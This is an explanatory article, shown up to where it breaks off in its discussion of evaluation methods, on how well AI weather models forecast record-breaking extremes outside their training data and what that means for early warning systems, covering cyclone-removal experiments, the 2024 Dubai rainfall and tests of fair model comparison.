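# How reliable AI-based early warning systems are when extreme weather goes beyond their training data

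## How AI-based weather warning systems work

An early warning system for weather consists of the instruments, forecast models, rules and people that an authority relies on to alert a population to a heatwave, storm, downpour or flood before it arrives. For more than half a century, these systems' forecasts came from physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion, a method known as numerical weather prediction. Since 2022, AI weather models have become a serious alternative. These neural networks learn from past weather data to forecast the next state of the atmosphere. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on most headline scores, but described it as "contested" whether that advantage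 extends to extreme weather.

### From observation to response

A weather warning system has seven parts, in sequence: observations, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, a weather forecast, a model of the hazard, a threshold for issuing an alert, the alert itself, and the response. *SIREN* (2026), a paper on AI agents for extreme-weather warning, describes an effective system as a "warning-to-action chain" in which the forecast is only one part.

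A flood warning for a mid-sized river starts with measurements of the atmosphere from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft. These measurements leave gaps, but a forecast has to start from a value at every point, so forecasting centres fill the gaps by data assimilation. A computer blends the newest measurements with a short forecast from a physics-based model and corrects for known instrument biases. The result, called the analysis, is a complete and physically balanced picture of the atmosphere. A weather model uses the analysis to forecast up to about two weeks ahead. The predicted rain then goes into a hazard model, which converts rainfall and soil wetness into river flow. For a heatwave, the hazard model would be a heat stress index that combines temperature and humidity. The warning service issues an alert if the forecast crosses a threshold, such as a 30% chance that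 the river tops its banks. The alert's effect depends on whether people receive it, believe it and have somewhere to go.

Machine learning is now used at every link in the warning chain, though very unevenly, and it has gone furthest in the weather forecast itself. In hazard forecasting, neural networks can replace the river model, or an AI weather model can feed a conventional river model if it outputs the right quantities. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) point out in *Farewell to the external AI models* that two well-known models, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, don't forecast rainfall, so neither can drive a flood model on its own. Further down the chain, *AI-based Approach in Early Warning Systems* (2025), a chapter on the Nordic countries, describes apps that use people's profiles and interests to tailor emergency information. *SIREN* proposes agents built on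 large language models that would gather evidence, assess risk and support the decision to warn. According to *SIREN*, human experts still do most of this work, and earlier agents largely stopped at hazard analysis and forecasting. Public authorities remain responsible for the official alert. Google's paper on its newest weather model, *WeatherNext 3* (2026), includes a disclaimer that the model's forecasts are not official warnings and that readers should defer to national services.

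AI-based warning systems depend most on physics-based models in the second step, estimating the current state of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose forecasts are the usual benchmark in this field, runs both a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Both start from the same operational analysis, which the IFS helps to produce. Smaller services also depend on physics-based models. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026) presents a low-cost AI warning system for African countries and lists reliance on the quality of data from GFS, the American physics-based model, as the system's first limitation.

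Developers are trying to make AI models less dependent on the analysis, the estimate of current weather produced by data assimilation. According to the abstract of *WeatherNext 3*, a forecast that starts only from an analysis inherits any bias in it, so the new model also takes in the latest images from geostationary satellites. Other developers want to skip data assimilation altogether. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether observations alone contain enough information for competitive forecasts. It adds that current systems still largely rely on traditional models for both their starting point and their training data.

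### How a physics-based model makes a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each one. It uses conservation laws for momentum, mass, energy and water to calculate how fast each value is changing. It then advances the values by a few minutes of simulated time, recalculates the rates, and repeats until it reaches the day being forecast.

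Anything smaller than a box has to be represented by a simplified formula, called a parameterisation. ECMWF's boxes are about 9 km across, too coarse for the updraught of a single thunderstorm, so the model approximates how such storms affect the air around them. Messori and colleagues caution that parameterisations which work well in most conditions may do worse in extremes, so a physics-based model can still produce a poor forecast. But its physical equations are not tied to the range of past weather and hold at 50 °C as they do at 35 °C. This is the basis of the argument that physics-based models are safer when the weather has no precedent.

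Almost every comparison includes two IFS products, HRES and IFS-ENS. HRES is a single high-resolution forecast, and IFS-ENS is an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread expresses uncertainty. ECMWF had already made HRES identical to the ensemble's control member, which starts from the unaltered analysis, before it renamed the HRES data stream "ENS control" in the May 2026 upgrade. Most published tests use the older name.

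### How an AI weather model makes a forecast

Nearly all AI weather models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ERA5 is a reanalysis, which means it combines decades of old observations with one fixed version of a physics-based model through data assimilation. Using a fixed version gives a continuous global record without the jumps that model upgrades would cause. ERA5 uses the 2016 version of the IFS, at a resolution of roughly 31 km. Developers generally train on about 40 years of ERA5, often starting in 1979. The training data is therefore partly the output of a physics-based model, and ECMWF states that it used no observations directly in training the current AIFS ensemble.

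In the first stage of training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six hours later. The training program measures the prediction's error against ERA5 across all places, heights and variables, then adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce it. ECMWF repeated this 300,000 times for the AIFS ensemble, with a batch of 16 examples each time. Small six-hour errors can still build on one another over longer forecasts, so a second stage follows. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes how the network runs on its own output for up to 12 steps, or 72 hours, and the training program corrects it based on the result.

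Many developers add some training on recent operational analyses, because ERA5 is not available in real time and differs from the data that daily forecasts start from. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which extends AIFS to longer forecasts, reports that the current operational analysis has a resolution of about 9 km and uses a model several versions newer than ERA5's.

To make a forecast, the operator supplies today's analysis. The network returns the atmosphere six hours ahead, takes that output as its next input, and after 60 such steps has reached day 15. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, write the procedure down for a model that uses the two most recent states:

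$$p(X^{1:T}\mid X^{0},X^{-1})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(X^{t}\mid X^{t-1},X^{t-2})$$

Here $X^{t}$ is the state of the global atmosphere at step $t$, and $X^{0}$ and $X^{-1}$ are the two starting states. The formula breaks the probability of a whole sequence of weather into a chain of one-step probabilities, so the network only has to learn a single step. Google's *WeatherNext 2* (2025), the announcement of an earlier model in the same family, reports that a forecast takes under a minute on one specialised chip, compared with hours on a supercomputer for a physics-based model.

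No equation of motion constrains that single step. The network's weights encode whatever regularities reduced its error on past data, and Messori and colleagues see no reason in principle to expect such a fit to be skilful outside the range of those data. It may still be skilful there if those regularities resemble the physics closely enough, but this has to be tested empirically.

AI forecasts can get worse even when only the starting data changes. Before the IFS upgrade of May 2026, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues ran several AI models from two months of analyses made with the new version. The IFS's own forecasts improved. Forecasts from two AI models trained only on ERA5 were roughly unaffected, while those from the three models with extra training on operational analyses, including AIFS, got worse. ECMWF retrained AIFS on data from the new IFS version before switching to it.

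### Single forecasts and ensembles

The first AI weather models were deterministic, meaning they gave one value for each place and time. Developers usually trained them to minimise squared error, which can lead to missed warnings. Suppose tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be 34 °C or 42 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38 °C, a temperature that will not occur. If heat alerts start at 40 °C, that forecast does not trigger one. The same averaging blurs storms and rainbands more at longer lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is for).

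An ensemble represents different possible outcomes with separate forecasts, called members. If 25 of 50 members exceed 40 °C, the forecast probability of exceeding 40 °C is 50%. Physics-based ensembles produce different forecasts by slightly changing the starting state and the model's formulas. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. At each step, it starts from random noise and refines it into a plausible state of the atmosphere. WeatherNext 2 is based on the method of Alet and colleagues, who trained four separate networks and gave each a new set of 32 random numbers at every step. The differences among the networks represent uncertainty from limited training data, and the random numbers represent the unpredictability of the weather itself.

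Their training objective differs from squared error too. For two members $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an outcome $y$ it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|$$

with lower values better. The second term gives credit for spread. In the example above, two members that both sit at 38 °C always score 4, whereas two members drawn independently from the true odds score 2 on average. Training on this measure removes the incentive to forecast the middle.

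The systems that come up most often in tests of extreme weather are these:

| System | Developer | Type | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | AI | Single forecast |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | AI | Single forecast |
| FuXi | Fudan University | AI | Single forecast |
| FourCastNet | Nvidia | AI | Single forecast |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | AI | Ensemble |
| WeatherNext 2 | Google | AI | Ensemble |
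| AIFS | ECMWF | AI | Both versions |
| HRES | ECMWF | Physics-based | Single forecast |
| IFS-ENS | ECMWF | Physics-based | Ensemble |

ECMWF has run AIFS operationally since February 2025. AIFS Single, the single-forecast version, is the one trained on squared error, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of forecasting for Alpine energy supply, reports that the ensemble version followed in July 2025 with 51 members.

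### Hits, misses and why rare events are the hard case

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the system issues a warning and whether the event happens. The hypothetical counts below cover 1,000 summer days in one city, where the temperature passed 40 °C on ten of those days.

| | Above 40 °C | Not above 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Warning issued | 7 hits | 8 false alarms |
| No warning | 3 misses | 982 correct quiet days |

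The service warned of 7 of the 10 dangerous days, and 8 of its 15 warnings were false alarms. It was right on 989 of the 1,000 days (98.9%), one fewer than if it had never issued a warning.

Probabilities need a different check, for calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. If the service gave a 30% chance of passing 40 °C on 20 of those days, the temperature should have passed 40 °C on about six of them. If it had done so on nine, the service's probabilities would have been too low, at least in this small sample.

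Average error hides rare events, much as the percentage of correct days does. A model that is off by 0.9 °C on 990 ordinary days and by 5 °C on ten hot days has an average error of 0.94 °C. That is lower than the average error of a model that is off by 1 °C every day, but the first model would be useless for heat warnings. GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 test targets and GenCast beat IFS-ENS on 97.2% of 1,320, but Messori and colleagues note that such headline figures rest largely on scores averaged over the globe and over every available day. The training objective is also an average, so the few extreme days that warnings exist for carry little weight in it.

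### How often records now fall

In a stable climate, new weather records become rarer the longer people keep measuring. If the yearly maxima are also independent, each of *n* years is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance that the latest year sets a record is 1/*n*. That is 5% in the 20th year and 1% in the 100th.

The present climate departs far from this rule. In *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025) divided the observed frequency of records by the frequency expected without warming. For all-time daily heat records on land, the ratio was about 4.1 over 2016–2024, reaching 5.5 in 2023 and 6.2 in 2024. In a stable climate, a place with about 70 years of data would have about a 1.4% chance of a new heat record each year; a ratio of 4.1 raises that to nearly 6%. Cold records occurred at half the expected rate or less. Records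 for the wettest day were over 40% more frequent than expected, but Fischer and colleagues urge caution about the rainfall results because the data are much less certain.

The departure can be even larger in individual regions. *Guest post* (Fischer, 2025), a plain-language account of the same research, describes how the Pacific Northwest of North America sets 14 records for five-day heat within 75 years, where a stable climate would produce about five. The frequency of heat records depends mainly on how fast the climate warms relative to natural year-to-year variability, so records would become less frequent if warming slowed, even if temperatures kept rising.

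These ratios are based on all-time records in data that go back to 1950. If an AI model's training data begin in 1979, the highest temperature they contain for any location is equal to or lower than the highest since 1950. Temperatures above the training maximum will therefore occur at least as often as all-time heat records.

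## Deciding whether an event lies outside the training data

Record-breaking weather can still fall within an AI model's training data. The model learns from the whole globe, so a temperature never recorded in Britain may be ordinary in the data for Kuwait. An event can also lie outside the training data when every variable is within its past range, if the combination is new. "Outside the training distribution" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own check.

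| What is new | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The value at that place | 43 °C where the old record is 40 °C | Compare it with the local maximum in the training data |
| The intensity, anywhere | A cyclone stronger than any in the data | Compare it with the strongest events of the same type worldwide |
| The combination | Strong wind and very humid air that have never coincided there | Examine the variables jointly |
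| The background climate | A familiar weather pattern in a much warmer world | Start forecasts from warmer states and look for drift |
| The inputs | Analyses from a new version of a physics-based model | Run the same AI model from the old and the new inputs |

One event can belong in several rows, and AI models cope much better with some of these changes than with others.

### Local records and record depth

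The local record is the easiest of these to check. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, a global test of heat, cold and wind forecasts, take the highest ERA5 value for each grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2021. They express how far a new value exceeds that record as a depth:

$$d=\frac{x-r}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the new value, $r$ is the old record and $s$ is the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's highest value. Suppose a town's July record is 40 °C and the standard deviation of its hottest July reading is 1.5 °C. A new reading of 43 °C has a depth of (43 − 40) / 1.5 = 2. In a town with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the same margin has a depth of 1. For cold records, the sign is reversed.

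Depth makes records comparable between climates, but it does not measure how far an event lies from a particular model's training data. The baseline in *Beyond the record* runs to 2021, while the AI models in that test were trained on data ending between 2018 and 2021. If the town set its 40 °C record in 2020 and its previous high was 39 °C, a model trained through 2018 would have to predict a temperature 4 °C above the local maximum in its training data. With the same $s$, that is a depth of about 2.7. Monthly records can instead overstate this distance, since a record for May may be lower than temperatures the same place reaches every July.

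Whether an event counts as outside the training data can also depend on the reference dataset. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated their comparison using ECMWF's operational analyses as the truth for 2022, but had to keep the old records from ERA5 because the analyses have no comparable historical archive. The two datasets have slightly different climatologies, so a value can cross the threshold in one and not in the other.

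### New intensities, new combinations and changed inputs

Determining whether an intensity is new to the model requires searching the whole training set. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that climate scientists usually compare a value with local statistics, whereas AI weather models often scale each variable by its global mean and standard deviation. A value five standard deviations from the local mean may therefore be unremarkable once it is scaled for the network. The "gray swans" of the title are events that are physically possible but absent from the record.

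New combinations of values are harder to find. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 with ERA5 data for the same area. The northward wind and the humidity about 1.5 km up were each near the top of their past range but not beyond it. A joint histogram, which counts how often each pair of values occurs, had no entries for the storm's pair of values. The northward flow of moisture, which depends on both wind and humidity, was unprecedented for the region.

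A joint histogram works for two variables, but someone has to know which two to choose. There is a general criterion, which is whether the new state $x$ lies in the convex hull of the training states $x_1,\dots,x_n$, meaning that it is a weighted average of them:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1$$

The Dubai paper notes that such criteria are difficult to evaluate for high-dimensional systems. The convex hull criterion would also be of little use for weather. Forty years of six-hourly data supply about 58,000 states, but a single global state consists of millions of numbers, so almost every new day lies outside the hull, including days with ordinary weather. Researchers therefore have to choose a few variables on physical grounds.

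Changes to an AI model's input data are unrelated to how extreme the weather is. ECMWF typically updates the IFS once or twice a year, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), and each update can alter the analyses that AI models start from. The May 2026 upgrade was one such change, and it worsened the forecasts of three AI models before any retraining. The public archive WeatherBench 2 holds GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts started from both ERA5 and IFS data, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the starting data.

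### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

The most direct evidence on unseen intensities comes from the cyclone study by Sun and colleagues, who deliberately removed strong storms from training data. They trained five versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, choosing that model because it needed much less computing power to train than newer ones. They measured storm strength by sea-level air pressure, which is lower at the centre of a stronger storm. Removing every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics excluded roughly the Category 3–5 cyclones and a quarter of all the data.

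| Version | Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Strong intensification, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | Similar to Full |
| No strong cyclones | Category 3–5 cyclones worldwide | Intensification stalls, or the storm weakens |
| No western Pacific | Category 3–5 cyclones in that basin | Intensification there, usually less than in Full |
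| No North Atlantic | Category 3–5 cyclones in that basin | Intensification there, usually less than in Full |

The researchers trained each of the five versions five times from different random weights, which made 25 models. They tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. For each storm, they ran every model from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 5,100 forecasts per version for each starting phase. ERA5 is too coarse to show the full depth of a cyclone, so "Category 5" here refers to ERA5 pressure, not the official wind scale.

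Hurricane Lee in 2023 is typical of the results. Its winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The Full and Random versions forecast this intensification about a day late, and the pressure fell below 970 hPa in nearly all their runs. In every run of the version trained without strong cyclones, the storm weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

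Over all 20 storms, the version trained without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day if the forecast began while the storm was still weak. Once the real storm approached 988 hPa, the forecast storm intensified much more slowly and its pressure hardly fell below 980 hPa. Forecasts that began after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa were worse, because they showed the storm weakening back towards the range in the training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

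Several possible explanations can be ruled out. The smaller training set was not the cause, since the Random version was trained on just as little data and did well. The reduced model was not worse in general, since its global scores, storm tracks and forecasts of Category 1–2 cyclones were about as good as the full model's. The network had also seen central pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms at higher latitudes often reach them and had remained in the training data. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts rather than condensing water vapour, and pressure and wind are related differently in them. To judge whether an intensity is unseen, the relevant comparison is therefore with storms that work the same way.

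Poor physics does not account for the difference between the versions. Above the surface layer, the pressure gradient in a cyclone approximately balances the forces that arise from the circling wind and the Earth's rotation:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V_g^2}{r}+fV_g$$

In this equation, $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ is the distance from the storm's centre, $V_g$ is the wind that would satisfy the balance, $g$ is gravity and $f$ is the effect of the Earth's rotation. ERA5 data satisfy the equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the full model's forecasts departed from it about as much as those of the model trained without strong cyclones, even though the full model forecast Category 5 storms far better.

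Some skill carried over between oceans. Versions trained without strong cyclones from just one basin still forecast intensification for all the tested storms there, and many of their forecasts had pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of 13 western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as the full model. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining shortfall may come from having fewer strong storms to learn from overall.

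This is strong evidence about FourCastNet. It may extend to newer models because they learn in a similar way, but Sun and colleagues did not retrain any of them. The experiment also tested a wider gap between the training data and the storm than an operational model is likely to face. The reduced model's training data stopped at 988 hPa, and its forecasts covered less than half of the difference between that limit and the real storm's pressure, which was below 970 hPa. A model trained on the full record has Category 5 storms in its training data, so a new record would lie much closer to that data. The most worrying result for warnings is that the reduced model forecast a moderate storm in place of a devastating one and gave no signal that it was wrong. Its pressures did fall slightly below 988 hPa, so a check against the training range might have flagged some forecasts, but it could not have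 shown how much stronger the real storm would become.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a different result for StormGen, a model that generates artificial rainstorms for estimating flood hazard. Its developers withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and then generated 32 storms from the initial rainfall of each. Many of the generated storms had combinations of duration and intensity within the withheld range. However, the developers had instructed StormGen to produce extreme storms, and a forecast model never gets such an instruction. Because the withheld range was defined by duration and intensity together, some of the generated storms may also have been new combinations of values that each appeared in the training data. The result supports using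 such models for planning, but it does not show whether a forecast model would identify a particular storm that is about to become extreme.

### The same failure in a three-variable system

Scher and Messori (2019), in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, had earlier produced a similar failure in a system simple enough to plot. The Lorenz-63 model, a classic toy model of chaos in the atmosphere, has three variables:

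$$\dot{x}=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \dot{y}=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \dot{z}=xy-\beta z$$

With $\sigma=10$, $\rho=28$ and $\beta=8/3$, the path of the Lorenz system traces two loops that resemble a butterfly's wings and switches between them irregularly. The same equations hold in both wings, so a network that learned them from one wing should be able to forecast in the other.

Networks trained on both wings usually made one-step errors below 0.03. Networks trained on only one wing had about the same error in that wing, but their error in the other was around 0.7, too large for the forecasts to be useful. Forecasts that started in the missing wing moved straight back to the wing in the training data, much as FourCastNet weakened cyclones it had no examples of. When Scher and Messori removed only the tip of a wing, the errors there were about ten times larger than elsewhere, but the forecasts remained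 reasonable and long simulations filled in the missing tip.

They also looked for the cause inside a network trained on both wings. They picked the 20 neurons in each layer whose output varied least in the left wing and fixed each neuron's output at its average. Forecasts in the left wing hardly changed, but errors in the right wing rose sharply. Fixing the neurons that varied least in the right wing had the opposite effect. The network had evidently learned a separate rule for each region instead of one rule for the whole system.

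Neural networks do not always fail where they lack training data. When Scher and Messori tested them on Lorenz-95, a ring of 40 connected points that looks more like a real atmosphere, forecasts were as accurate in the excluded regions as anywhere else. This was not a test of extremes, because they defined the regions by the strength of waves around the ring, and one region held only states in which every wave was relatively weak. Their networks for this system applied the same weights at every point of the ring, so what the networks learned at one point applied at all the others. AI weather models also share weights across locations, though to differing degrees.

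### Dubai, April 2024

On 16 April 2024 the United Arab Emirates had its heaviest rain on record. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that the highest 24-hour total was 259.5 mm and that Dubai Airport received 144 mm, a year and a half's worth of rain. In ERA5, 12-hour rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around Dubai peaked at 60 mm, compared with a maximum of 33 mm between 1979 and 2021.

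GraphCast and AIFS nevertheless forecast the event. Five days ahead, both predicted a peak above 50 mm and got the timing right to within 6 to 12 hours. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm near Dubai, and AIFS showed comparable skill. FuXi predicted the right timing and circulation five days ahead, but only about 25 mm of rain. Its one-day forecast reached 44 mm, so the low five-day value is probably due more to blurring, which grows with lead time, than to the event's rarity.

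ECMWF found that its own physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm accurately, so the case is not evidence that AI models have an advantage. The AI model's success was also in predicting an average in ERA5, whose coarse grid is known to limit its rainfall data. Someone planning for flooding at an airport would also need the local rainfall total.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could forecast such an event. It could extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai, or it could apply what it learned from storms of the same kind elsewhere that were at least as strong, which they call translocation. Translocation only works if the training data contain such a storm.

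The first of three pieces of evidence for translocation is that the training data contained similar storms. Dubai's rain came from a mid-latitude low-pressure system, and ERA5 contains many such storms between 20°N and 50°N with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The unusual pairing of wind and humidity was also common in these storms.

For the second piece of evidence, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each input would alter the forecast rainfall over Dubai six hours later. GraphCast depended mainly on nearby conditions but also on points around the world, and AIFS depended on a wide band of latitudes. No weather system travels that far in six hours. The result is compatible with the models having learned from distant storms, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't prove they did.

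The third is an experiment on GraphCast's training. Sun and colleagues took ERA5 data for 2008–2017 and capped the rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours, close to Dubai's old maximum. They left the Dubai data unchanged and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. The new forecast for April 2024 still predicted the circulation correctly, but its rainfall peaked only slightly above 30 mm. The model's average scores for 72 dates in 2024 hardly changed, and rainfall in the tropics stayed much the same.

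That experiment shows that rainfall in other regions affects the forecast for Dubai, but it is less conclusive about extrapolation. The researchers left the strong storms in the data with false rainfall totals, which taught the model that storms like this one never bring more than 30 mm. Even a model capable of extrapolating from weak storms could have learned that false limit. A cleaner test would be to remove the storms and retrain from scratch, as in the cyclone study, but Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive for GraphCast or AIFS. They did not run the capping test on AIFS, so translocation remains an inference for that model.

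Training on stronger storms also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The five heaviest mid-latitude rainstorms in the 2020–2023 test data brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, all within the global training range, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts of them peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that extrapolation is not a viable explanation for Dubai, though they add that blurring could have hidden a limited ability to extrapolate.

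Given the result on ocean basins, translocation is the best available explanation for Dubai. Messori and colleagues also suggest it may succeed where good analogues exist elsewhere. This is encouraging for places with short or sparse records, including much of Africa, but translocation offers little help with an event that would be the strongest of its type anywhere.

### Forecasts that start from a warmer atmosphere

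Climate change can also shift the conditions in which ordinary weather takes place. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) separates forecasting rare events from predicting how the climate responds to a forcing outside the observed range. Scher and Messori's experiments with toy systems suggest that this response is hard to learn from a narrow record. They trained neural networks on Lorenz systems, using a small range of a slowly changing parameter. Outside that range, forecasts were often worse when the networks received the parameter's value as an extra input than when they did not. Wider training ranges helped, more so for Lorenz-95. Forecasting the weather ten days ahead is easier, because the warmth is already in the starting state and the model only has to preserve it.

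Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested this with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They ran a ten-day forecast from every day of three years: 1955, which was about 1.4 °C colder than 2023; 2023 itself; and 2049 in a physics-based climate simulation, about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. The typical temperature error in 2049 was comparable to that in 2023, and somewhat larger in 1955. But the global average temperature drifted during the forecasts, by roughly these amounts over ten days:

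| Model | Start in 1955 | Start in 2023 | Start in 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 °C | Close to zero | −0.4 °C |
| GraphCast | +0.3 °C | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.3 °C | −0.3 °C | −0.7 °C |

AIFS drifted towards the climate of its training data, whether it started from a warmer or a colder climate. Pangu-Weather cools in any climate, so only about 0.4 °C of its cooling in 2049 is specific to the warmer world, the same as for AIFS. GraphCast's figure for 2049 looks good because its cooling over land and its warming over the tropical oceans cancel out. All three models cooled over land, where heat warnings apply, and the cooling was strongest in many of the places that had warmed most.

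A bias of a few tenths of a degree would seldom affect whether a service issues a heat warning. But the reported biases are averages over the globe and the whole year, and Rackow and colleagues did not examine extremes separately. The test may also have favoured AIFS and GraphCast, because both had extra training on IFS data and the 2049 simulation came from a version of the IFS.

Models differed more in a study of a single storm. In February 2017 an atmospheric river, a long, narrow band of very moist air, reached northern California and contributed to damage at the Oroville Dam that forced more than 150,000 people to evacuate. In *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) altered the forecasts' starting conditions to match a pre-industrial climate and then a high-emissions climate of the late 21st century. They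 forecast every version with four AI models and compared how the forecasts differed between versions with the differences from MPAS-A, a physics-based model.

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast kept most of the added warmth throughout the storm, while AFNO (the network design behind FourCastNet) and its successor SFNO had lost nearly all of it after 24 hours. MPAS-A produced 5–6% more water vapour over the dam in the present climate than in the pre-industrial one. AFNO, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast gave similar increases, but SFNO gave very little. For the late-century climate, MPAS-A added about 4 kg of water vapour per square metre at the storm's first peak and 6 kg at its second, and the AI models all added less.

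AFNO and SFNO's failure to retain the added warmth depended on how Baño-Medina and colleagues had warmed the atmosphere. Air expands as it warms, so pressure surfaces should sit higher in a warmer atmosphere. In the runs where the two models lost the warmth, the researchers had raised the temperature but left the pressure surfaces where they were, a combination that does not occur in nature. When they adjusted the heights and pressures to match, both models kept much more of the warmth, and SFNO's pattern came close to that of MPAS-A. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast did worse with the adjusted fields. The impossible combination of inputs therefore caused part of AFNO and SFNO's apparent inability to handle a warmer climate. Even with consistent inputs, SFNO's response remained too weak over the ocean. The study covers only one storm and uses another model's simulation as the truth for a climate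 that no one has observed.

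## Testing forecasts of unprecedented events fairly

Two groups tested HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking weather in 2020 and came to opposite conclusions. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that HRES forecast the records better, and titled their paper *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. According to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, the AI forecasts contained more information about such events. Messori and colleagues argue that differences in method explain much of the apparent disagreement in this literature. A tester has four main choices to make before scoring any forecast:

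| Choice | Options in published tests |
|---|---|
| Events | Local records, high percentiles or fixed values, with or without the cases where no extreme occurred |
| Reference data | ERA5, ECMWF's operational analysis or weather stations |
| Kind of forecast | A single forecast, an ensemble, or a single forecast converted into probabilities |
| Score | The error on observed extremes, or a score over all cases that counts only the extreme range |

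### Which events count

Most tests of unprecedented weather use local records, but they define a record in different ways. Zhang and colleagues compared each value with the highest one at that place in that calendar month, at any of four times of day. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared each value only with values at the same hour, so an unusually warm night could also set a record.

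Records are rare even in a global test. *Towards Fair Comparisons* tested each model on about 20 million pairs of forecast and outcome per variable and lead time, and roughly one pair in 700 was a monthly heat record. These cases are not independent, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells for several days. In the 2022 data of Van Velthoven and colleagues, only 28 land cases exceeded the old heat record by more than two standard deviations, and a few weather systems may account for all of them.

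The tester also decides whether to keep every case, only those where a record occurred, or only those where both models forecast a record. This choice can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, on the wind records that ERA5 shows for 2020, HRES had a smaller typical error than GraphCast two days ahead (1.35 against 1.59 m/s). On the 824 cases where both models had forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the smaller error (0.90 against 1.11 m/s).

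### Which data count as the truth

Global tests usually score forecasts against ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, which disagree about when records fall. Wessel and colleagues counted heat records over land in 2022 in both datasets, using the ERA5 maxima for 1979–2017 as the thresholds. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both, or 51% of the ERA5 records and 40% of those in the operational analysis. Many of the others were near misses, on similar days and in nearby grid cells. Agreement was better for milder extremes, with 65% of the ERA5 values above the 90th percentile also above it in the operational analysis.

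The counts differ mainly because the datasets come from different models. The operational analysis has a much finer grid than ERA5, which matters most in mountains and along coasts, and uses a newer version of the IFS. Both counts take their records from ERA5, so any constant difference between the datasets moves the threshold for breaking a record. Which dataset shows more broken records can also depend on the grid. On a coarser 1.5° grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues counted more heat records in ERA5 (5,129) than in the operational analysis (3,514) for the same year.

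They also showed how much this matters for rankings. They took the heat records that ERA5 shows for 2020 and measured the errors of the same two-day forecasts against each dataset in turn:

| Model | Typical error against ERA5 | Typical error against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |

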